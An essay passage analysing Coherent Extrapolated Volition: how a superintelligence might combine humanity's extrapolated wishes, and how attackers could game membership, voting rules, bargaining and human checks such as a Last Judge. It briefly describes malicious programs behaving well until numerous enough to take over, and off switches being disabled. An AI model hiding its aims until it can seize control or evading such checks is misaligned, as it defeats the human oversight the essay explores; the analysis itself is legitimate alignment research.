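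A class of possible minds also needs weights. For every possible person who loves the river, there could be one who hates it, and if they all counted equally, their wishes might cancel out on almost everything. One reader feared that humans from very odd branches would outnumber us, and saw no reason to include them automatically. The same reader argued that if the Roman Empire had survived and taken over the world, its CEV should depend on Roman ethics and the Roman population, and the result would probably still be a very good utopia with some features we would dislike.

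Max H replied that the choice of who counts belongs inside CEV. The machine would start with roughly everyone alive above some level of development, and the list would then grow or shrink according to their extrapolated wishes. Hubinger accepted that ordinary CEV might do this anyway, but thought that fixing the order in advance would remove bad incentives. This is a fair point, since someone planning a massacre today may be less tempted if he knows that his victims will count than if he knows only that the survivors might restore them. But Hubinger's first stage doesn't quite guarantee that the victims will count, because the survivors could still say no.

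Martín Soto liked the idea of first settling who counts, but objected that people too selfish or careless to do it unprompted would get hundreds of other things wrong too. When Yudkowsky revised his own rules, he argued that the first version should avoid steps that nobody can undo, because an extra rule is often easier to add later than to remove.

Neither Hubinger's version nor Max H's deals with the possibility that worried Yudkowsky most about membership. If 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish after extrapolation, he admitted, they might rewrite the procedure to include only themselves. Suppose that in a group of 100, each of the eighty favours excluding the other twenty at +0.3, and each of the twenty objects at −1:

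80 × 0.3 + 20 × (−1) = 24 − 20 = +4

The exclusion passes, in Max H's version when the list first shrinks. In Hubinger's version, the same people answer much the same question in the first stage, so the twenty may be removed before anyone asks what they want for the world. If the eighty cared a little less, at +0.2 each, the total would be −4 and the twenty would stay in either version.

Hubinger's wording might help slightly. The twenty are plainly human, so a machine that treated "which minds count as human?" as a question about what the word "human" means would include them whatever the eighty preferred. But then the builders would have decided in advance that every human counts, and the first stage would settle only difficult cases such as copies and embryos.

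The builders could also let the list grow but never shrink. The eighty could then add 400 people like themselves, which would reduce the twenty to 4% of the total. Yudkowsky also mentioned that the eighty might make sure the twenty grew up selfish too. A snapshot of the twenty's minds would prevent this only if the eighty could not replace it, but the initial dynamic is supposed to let humanity replace anything.

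A reader named Christian Rovner told Yudkowsky that this made him uncomfortable. Yudkowsky answered that if people have inalienable rights, a machine can learn about them only from people who believe in them. He guessed that humanity would choose to write a Bill of Rights into the next version. But he refused to write one into the first version, because that would amount to taking over the world and he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong. His position is consistent, but it doesn't guarantee the twenty any protection. If the builders can make only one promise that later votes can't undo, a good candidate seems to be that nobody loses their place on the list, since a mistake in that promise would probably do less harm than a mistake in most other rights.

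### What happened before the record

All these designs keep whatever was in people's minds at the recorded moment, including anything a manipulator had already put there, and a more secure record is harder to correct. If the company instilled in Ruth a wish to obey the chairman in 2026, a snapshot taken in 2027 would preserve that wish even if someone later tried to free her from it.

Choosing an earlier date for the snapshot avoids recent manipulators but brings in older ones. Yudkowsky pointed out that the America of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. A snapshot from 1800 would be free of modern advertising and chatbots, but it would include slaveholders and enslaved people they had forbidden to learn to read. Extrapolation might lead all of them to better wishes, but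 if so, it could probably also undo much of what advertising has done to us.

People may also want to keep views that their surroundings have pushed them into. A questioner in *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* suggested that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they play, and that some of these games make them want to keep their views from changing through further reflection. If someone's standing among their friends depends on never doubting a cause, they might ask for their view of it not to be extrapolated. CEV is meant to follow people's wishes about how they are extrapolated, and a snapshot would include this wish even if the person changed friends the following year and was embarrassed by it.

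Builders with several snapshots could compare them. If Ruth's extrapolated wishes from 2020 and 2025 agreed but those from 2027 were completely different, the machine could search for a cause between 2025 and 2027. It might find the company's implant, or it might find that she had a child in 2026 and saw the world differently afterwards. Comparing snapshots would not help a boy whose father had taught him cruelty from birth, because his wishes would look the same in every snapshot.

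## Rules for combining wishes and checks on the result

A boy whose father taught him cruelty from birth has no better earlier self to recover, so CEV will sometimes draw on minds that nobody can repair. The builders can still limit how much a few such minds affect everyone else. The rule for combining people's wishes determines how many people an attacker has to kill, add or convert to change the answer. Somebody can also check the answer before the machine acts on it.

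### The mean and the median

Statisticians measure this kind of protection with the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of the data that someone must replace to move a result as far as they like. Replacing one number is enough to do this to the mean. If 99 of 100 people answer 0 and the last answers a billion, the mean is ten million. The median, the middle value when the numbers are put in order, has a breakdown point of about one half. If an attacker chooses the answers of ten of the 100 people, the median still lies between the 40th and the 51st of the 90 honest answers.

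People's wishes add up to more than zero exactly when their mean is above zero, so the toy example has the mean's weakness unless the builders limit how much one person can count. With a limit of 1 in either direction, an attacker has to turn three of the ten opponents into strong supporters, which moves the total from −4 to +2.

He may not need to do anything to the opponents. Suppose five of the sixty weak supporters agree to take a drug that makes them care passionately about the proposal, raising their support from +0.1 to +1 each. The total rises by 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, to +0.5, and the proposal passes. Nobody has died, and the five are glad they took the drug, so extrapolation is unlikely to undo the change.

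A method called majority judgement comes closer to the median. Each person scores an outcome, the scores are listed from lowest to highest, and the group's score is the one a fixed fraction of the way up the list, usually half. Hoang (2020), in *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, suggests this method for powerful algorithms such as YouTube's video recommender. The algorithm would predict what better-informed and more thoughtful versions of people would want, and then combine the predictions.

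In the toy example, the ten opponents come first on the list, then the thirty who don't care, then the sixty supporters. The middle of the list falls among the supporters, so the proposal passes without any interference. To stop it, an attacker would have to turn eleven supporters against it. The five volunteers' drug would not have changed the result, because they were already above the middle.

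The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Hoang mentions, describes a related problem. Any voting rule for three or more options either makes one voter a dictator, excludes some option in advance, or sometimes rewards voters for misreporting what they want. A machine that reads minds would prevent misreporting, but people could still change what they really want, as the volunteers did.

The median limits the influence of extreme preferences by ignoring how strongly people hold them. Ten people who would lose a river they love count for no more than ten who would mildly prefer to keep it. Yudkowsky wanted a strongly opposed minority to be able to counter a lukewarm majority, which the median never allows.

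Lowering the limit on each person's number is a compromise between the two rules, but it has the same drawback. At a limit of 0.5, turning a strong opponent into a strong supporter moves the total by 1 instead of 2. But the ten opponents now contribute only −5, so the supporters' +6 outweighs them even without an attack. A rule that uses only the numbers can't distinguish ten people who love a river from ten people whose minds someone has taken control of.

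Even with a high breakdown point, the result can also change from yes to no when a few people change their minds. If 51 people are at +1 and 49 at −1, the median is +1, but changing the minds of two supporters moves it to −1. This is still within the range of honest opinion, which is all that a high breakdown point guarantees.

The median has a practical advantage over the sum because it needs less information. The sum works only if one person's −1 means the same as another's, and Hoang thinks finding a common scale will take more work. To check whether the median is above zero, the machine mostly needs data on whether each person's score is above or below zero.

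None of this helps against someone who can add unlimited numbers of people. Dr Evil's trillion copies far outnumber everyone else, so they would control the median as completely as the mean unless the builders gave copies less weight. Hoang worries about a similar takeover by software. In his design, many separate programs do each job, so that a few hacked ones can't control the result. But malicious new programs might behave well until there were enough of them to take over.

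### Keeping only what everyone wants

The strictest rule keeps only the wishes that every person's extrapolated volition contains. Suppose Ann wants water, medicine and music festivals, Bob wants water and medicine, and Carl wants water and festivals. Water is the only wish all three share, so the machine provides only water. If Carl dies, the machine provides water and medicine. If instead Dana, who wants only medicine, joins the three, the four share no wish and the machine provides nothing.

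If everybody in a group shares a wish, everybody in any smaller part of the group shares it too. Removing people can therefore never shrink the answer, and adding people can never enlarge it, provided that the others' wishes stay the same. An attacker who wants the machine to do more has to remove everyone who doesn't share his wish. In the toy example that means forty people, including the thirty who don't care.

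Shrinking the answer is much easier, because one person can remove any wish from it. Among eight billion people there will almost always be someone who does. If each person had one chance in a billion of lacking a particular wish, independently of everyone else, the chance that all eight billion shared it would be about

e⁻⁸ ≈ 0.0003

or one in three thousand. Even the wish not to become paperclips might not survive.

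The builders could relax the rule and keep every wish that at least 99% of people share. The machine would then be more useful, but killing people could remove wishes as well as add them. If 99 of 100 people share a wish and one of the 99 dies, 98 of the remaining 99 share it, which is just under 99%, so the machine drops it. The relaxed rule also lets 99 people agree to hurt the hundredth. A higher threshold would make that harder, but it might also let a tiny minority who think death is good for people stop the machine from curing old age.

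### When a no counts for more than a yes

Under Yudkowsky's rule that the machine should be slower to say yes than no, the amount of agreement a wish requires also depends on how many possible futures it rules out. If a thousand futures are equally possible, a wish to avoid ten of them leaves 990 open and should require little agreement. A wish to steer into one of ten particular futures rules out the other 990 and should require much more.

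Suppose support has to be at least twice as strong as opposition. The sixty supporters have a combined weight of 6, so the proposal passes only if the opposition falls to 3 or less. An attacker has to remove seven opponents rather than five, or add 140 copies of a weak supporter rather than 41.

The same ratio makes blocking easier. Take a proposal with ninety weak supporters, at +0.1 each, and no opponents. If an attacker turns five of the supporters into strong opponents, support is 8.5 and opposition is 5. Support would have to be at least 10, so the proposal fails. Under the plain sum he would have to turn nine, because turning eight leaves 8.2 − 8 = +0.2. Higher ratios make the difference larger:

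| Support must be | Opponents to remove so that the first proposal passes | Supporters to turn so that the second proposal fails |
|---|---|---|
| More than opposition | 5 | 9 |
| At least twice opposition | 7 | 5 |
| At least five times opposition | 9 | 2 |
| At least ten times opposition | 10 | 1 |

Majority judgement has the same trade-off. If the group's score is the fifth-lowest of a hundred people's scores, five people can lower it as far as they like, but it takes 96 people to raise it as far as they like.

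Whether it is worth making blocking easier depends on what happens when the machine does nothing. Wrongly blocking a construction project beside a river usually does little harm, since people can reconsider it later, but if a plague is about to kill everybody, wrongly blocking a response could let everyone die. Yudkowsky's version partly allows for this, because it requires less agreement to avoid a few terrible futures, as preventing the plague would.

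But a faction could exploit the lower standard by asking for one prohibition at a time. If each prohibition rules out a different ten of the thousand futures, 99 prohibitions leave only ten, which could be the ten the faction wanted. The machine would have to consider the combined effect of the prohibitions as well as each one separately.

When Yudkowsky reconsidered these rules, he worried mainly that people who must compromise on every change to the procedure might never agree on how to stop compromising. He therefore thought a sufficiently strong win might need to allow a complete rewrite of the initial dynamic. The worry is reasonable, but allowing such a rewrite would make a single successful manipulation much more valuable, because whoever won that vote could also choose the rule for every later one.

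### Bargaining with fanatics

The machine could combine people's extrapolated volitions through bargaining over everything at once, instead of adding up wishes one proposal at a time. Arbital's account refers to the *parliamentary model*, which Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 for people who are unsure which ethical theory is right. Each theory has delegates, who negotiate and vote. In CEV the delegates would represent people, so a vegan's delegate could give way on other matters in return for protections for animals.

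The delegates have to negotiate as if a lottery would settle the vote, with an option that has 1% of the votes getting a 1% chance of winning. The machine doesn't actually hold a lottery, but negotiating this way gives minorities bargaining power, because even a small group's vote seems to carry some risk for everyone else.

If the negotiations fail, the delegates therefore expect something like a randomly chosen dictator. Thomas Cederborg, who studies which goals would be safe to give a superintelligence, noticed that this causes a problem when a few people want others to suffer. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), he imagines a tiny group of fanatics who sincerely believe everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment.

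Arbital gives some numbers. Suppose 1% of people are fanatics who would impose an outcome worth −100 to everyone else, and the rest would choose an outcome worth +1. What an ordinary person can expect if there is no deal is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

The delegates of ordinary people would accept an empty future, because it is worth 0. They would also let the fanatics use every galaxy however they liked if the fanatics promised not to hurt anyone.

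In Cederborg's own thought experiment the fanatics don't make that promise, and a superintelligence could devise punishments far worse than −100. Suppose the worst is −1,000,000. Without a deal, ordinary people face an expected value of about −9,999, so their delegates would vote for a guaranteed punishment worth −9,000. The fanatics' delegates would agree if they preferred a guaranteed punishment to a 1% chance of a much worse one.

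The more harm the machine can do, the fewer fanatics an attacker has to create. If fanatics make up a share *p* of the population, ordinary people's expectation is negative whenever the fanatics' outcome is worse than −(1 − *p*)/*p*. For one fanatic in a thousand, that threshold is −999. A plain sum with a limit on each person's number doesn't have this problem. If one fanatic wants to punish the other 99 people, their combined −99 far outweighs his +1.

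Yudkowsky conceded the point in a signed note he added to Arbital's page in 2023. He called it more than sufficient reason not to start from a random dictator. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably see the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. Cederborg points out that nobody had noticed the problem for over a decade, which is a bad sign for rules that have had less scrutiny.

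A different starting point for the negotiations would remove the fanatics' threat. For example, the machine could do nothing if the delegates fail to agree. But the builders would still have to decide how many delegates must agree. If all of them must, one fanatic can block everything. If a majority is enough, any united majority, however narrow, could do anything it wanted to everyone else. This is why Cederborg doesn't simply drop the pretence of a lottery.

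His own remedy is to restrict which wishes enter the negotiations. The machine would ignore any wish about a person called Steve unless the wish expressed concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the machine considering it. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve would then give them no bargaining power.

This is a good rule against cruelty, but it has gaps. A missionary who wants to convert Steve by force to save him from hell may be sincerely concerned for his well-being. Somebody who altered Steve's mind could make him approve of almost anything. The rule also protects only the people whose wishes the machine combines, so it might not protect minds that somebody wanted to create in order to torture.

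Cederborg thinks his objection is decisive against any AI that does what a group wants, because one person among billions has no meaningful influence over what the group wants done to that person. Democratic laws pose the same problem, which constitutional rights partly solve. His rule is in effect such a right, so the builders would have to choose it themselves. *Position* also proposes a minimum of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that aggregated preferences can't override. Changing people's minds wouldn't directly lower this minimum, but an honest and law-abiding machine could still ruin the river if the law allowed it.

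The builders can't leave the choice of rule to a clever AI. In the discussion of *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that people disagree about how to settle disagreements, so an AI would need some rule for combining their views before it could recommend one. His critic doubts that anyone will give the first superhuman AIs a goal based on people's combined wishes, partly because the builders would rather have those AIs follow the builders' own goals. Cederborg replies that somebody could still build a CEV later, perhaps with the help of those first AIs.

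### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky considered having a *Last Judge*, a tolerant, broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only 1 (go) or 0 (stop). Because the builders would learn nothing else, they couldn't keep adjusting the machine until they liked the result. Arbital suggests that the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0.

The judge's job would be difficult, because even a good future might look dreadful to someone from the present. Arbital points out that if the ancient Greeks had checked CEV's answer, they might have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky imagined a judge examining a future in which infants grow into strange minds of their own, and having to weigh their parents' weeping against learned arguments that this is right. If his al-Qaeda programmers needed a judge, he would advise them to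 set up many safeguards to keep themselves from learning that everyone ends up an atheist and being tempted to interfere.

A Last Judge who looks only at the outcome doesn't learn why people want it. A solar system full of paperclips would certainly get a 0. A new dam would look like an ordinary decision, even if its backers had drowned five opponents to get it approved. Suppose that one answer in ten comes from a manipulated population. The judge stops 20% of those answers, and also 10% of the honest ones, because they contain shocks too. Among the answers that the judge approves, the share from manipulated populations is

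(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 9%

The judge's approval is very weak evidence that nobody interfered. If the manipulated answers were obvious disasters and the judge stopped 95% of them, the share of approved answers that were manipulated would fall to about 0.6%.

The builders could instead let an extrapolated version of the judge decide, one who would know how the answer had come about. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* (2023), Cederborg describes several ways this could fail. Reckless people might remove the off switch. Sensible people might disable it if it kept stopping the machine and they feared a rival was about to launch something worse.

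A more serious problem is that the builders may have made the same mistake about human minds when extrapolating the judge as when extrapolating everyone else. In one of Cederborg's examples, they try to extrapolate the judge, Steve, but produce something that isn't quite human. It understands this, is uncomfortable overruling humans, and lets a terrible plan go ahead. The real Steve doesn't object either, because he doesn't understand what is wrong with the plan.

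As a precaution, the builders might accept only an extrapolated judge who approves of how they produced him. This could make the problem worse, because it may rule out the judges who would have noticed the mistake. Cederborg still thinks a judge might be worth having. He compares having one to wearing a seat belt, which is dangerous only if the driver thinks it makes crashes harmless.

Manipulating the judge does limited damage because the judge can't choose a future. An attacker who wants his own proposal carried out has to change the answer and then get it past the judge, though controlling the judge is enough to stop the machine.

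If there are nine judges and any one of them can stop the machine, the attacker must corrupt all nine to get a terrible answer through, but only one to block a good answer. Even if all nine are honest, they will block 61% of good answers if each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good answer, independently of the others. If stopping the machine takes five objections, they will block fewer than one in a thousand. The attacker would then have to corrupt five judges, whether to block a good answer or to get a terrible one through.

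The check also depends on where the judges come from. If a company has altered 4% of people, a randomly chosen judge has a 96% chance of being unaltered, but may see nothing unusual in the result. If a government has run every school for two generations, the result might shock an outsider, but every judge from that country will have gone to those schools. The builders could look for a judge abroad, or have the judge compare the result with one from an earlier snapshot of the population.

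### The contributors' vote

Arbital describes another check, for the case in which most people turn out to be selfish and would happily let others own and hurt created minds. It works as follows:

1. The machine extrapolates everyone, ignoring any worries they have about the check itself.
2. It extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, gives each a weight based on their contribution, and lets them vote yes or no on everyone's answer.
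3. If they vote no, the machine extrapolates everyone again. This time it leaves out the parts of people that, given unchecked power, would neither consult others nor care about their welfare.
4. The contributors vote on this fallback. If they reject it too, the machine shuts down safely.

The machine also removes the contributors' thoughts about whether voting no could get them something better. They are supposed to judge only whether the answer is too horrible to allow. The fallback is somewhat fitting, because people who think it is fine to disregard others can hardly object when others leave them out.

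The extrapolated contributors would have all the machine's information, including who drowned the five opponents. But they might still not vote no, because a dam is not too horrible to allow. The builders could use the contributors' knowledge by also asking them whether anyone had obtained the answer by killing or manipulating people.

The fallback removes selfishness but may leave other effects of manipulation in place. If the company has made Ruth obedient to its chairman but still kind to everyone else, the machine might keep her obedience. An attacker could also use the fallback against his opponents. Suppose he makes the ten opponents ruthless, and the contributors reject the first answer for an unrelated reason. The fallback might then leave out the opponents' wishes, and the sixty supporters would win by +6.

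The contributors are also an easier target than humanity, because there are far fewer of them and some have much more weight. If one funder has 40% of the weight and the chief scientist has 15%, an attacker who controls both controls the vote. He still can't write the answer, but he can choose between everyone's answer, the fallback and a shutdown. A rich attacker might not have to manipulate anybody, since he could gain weight by funding the project.

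### Shutting down when there is no answer

Yudkowsky wanted the attempt to fail "visibly and safely" if people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate. He expected it to fail early and harmlessly if the machine couldn't predict people's moral judgements, or if it predicted that people wouldn't want a mere machine without an immortal soul to predict them.

According to Arbital, ordinary disagreement, such as over pizza toppings, is not a reason to shut down. If the machine finds no agreement at all, even about not being turned into paperclips, the builders have probably defined extrapolation badly and should rethink the definition. But they shouldn't need a dozen attempts, because a definition that passed only after that many would probably still have flaws that the check had missed.

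Suppose that 90% of the builders' definitions have a serious flaw and that their tests catch 80% of the flawed ones. Out of a hundred definitions, 18 flawed ones and 10 sound ones would pass on average. A definition that passed would still have a 64% chance of being flawed.

Manipulation could make a shutdown less likely, because indoctrinated people may agree with each other more than free people do. Two generations taught in the government's schools might have firm, clear and compatible wishes, so the machine would find plenty of coherence. Somebody who wanted a shutdown could make people more divided or more confused about what they want. A rival project might benefit from this, because a CEV that had shut itself down could no longer stop it.
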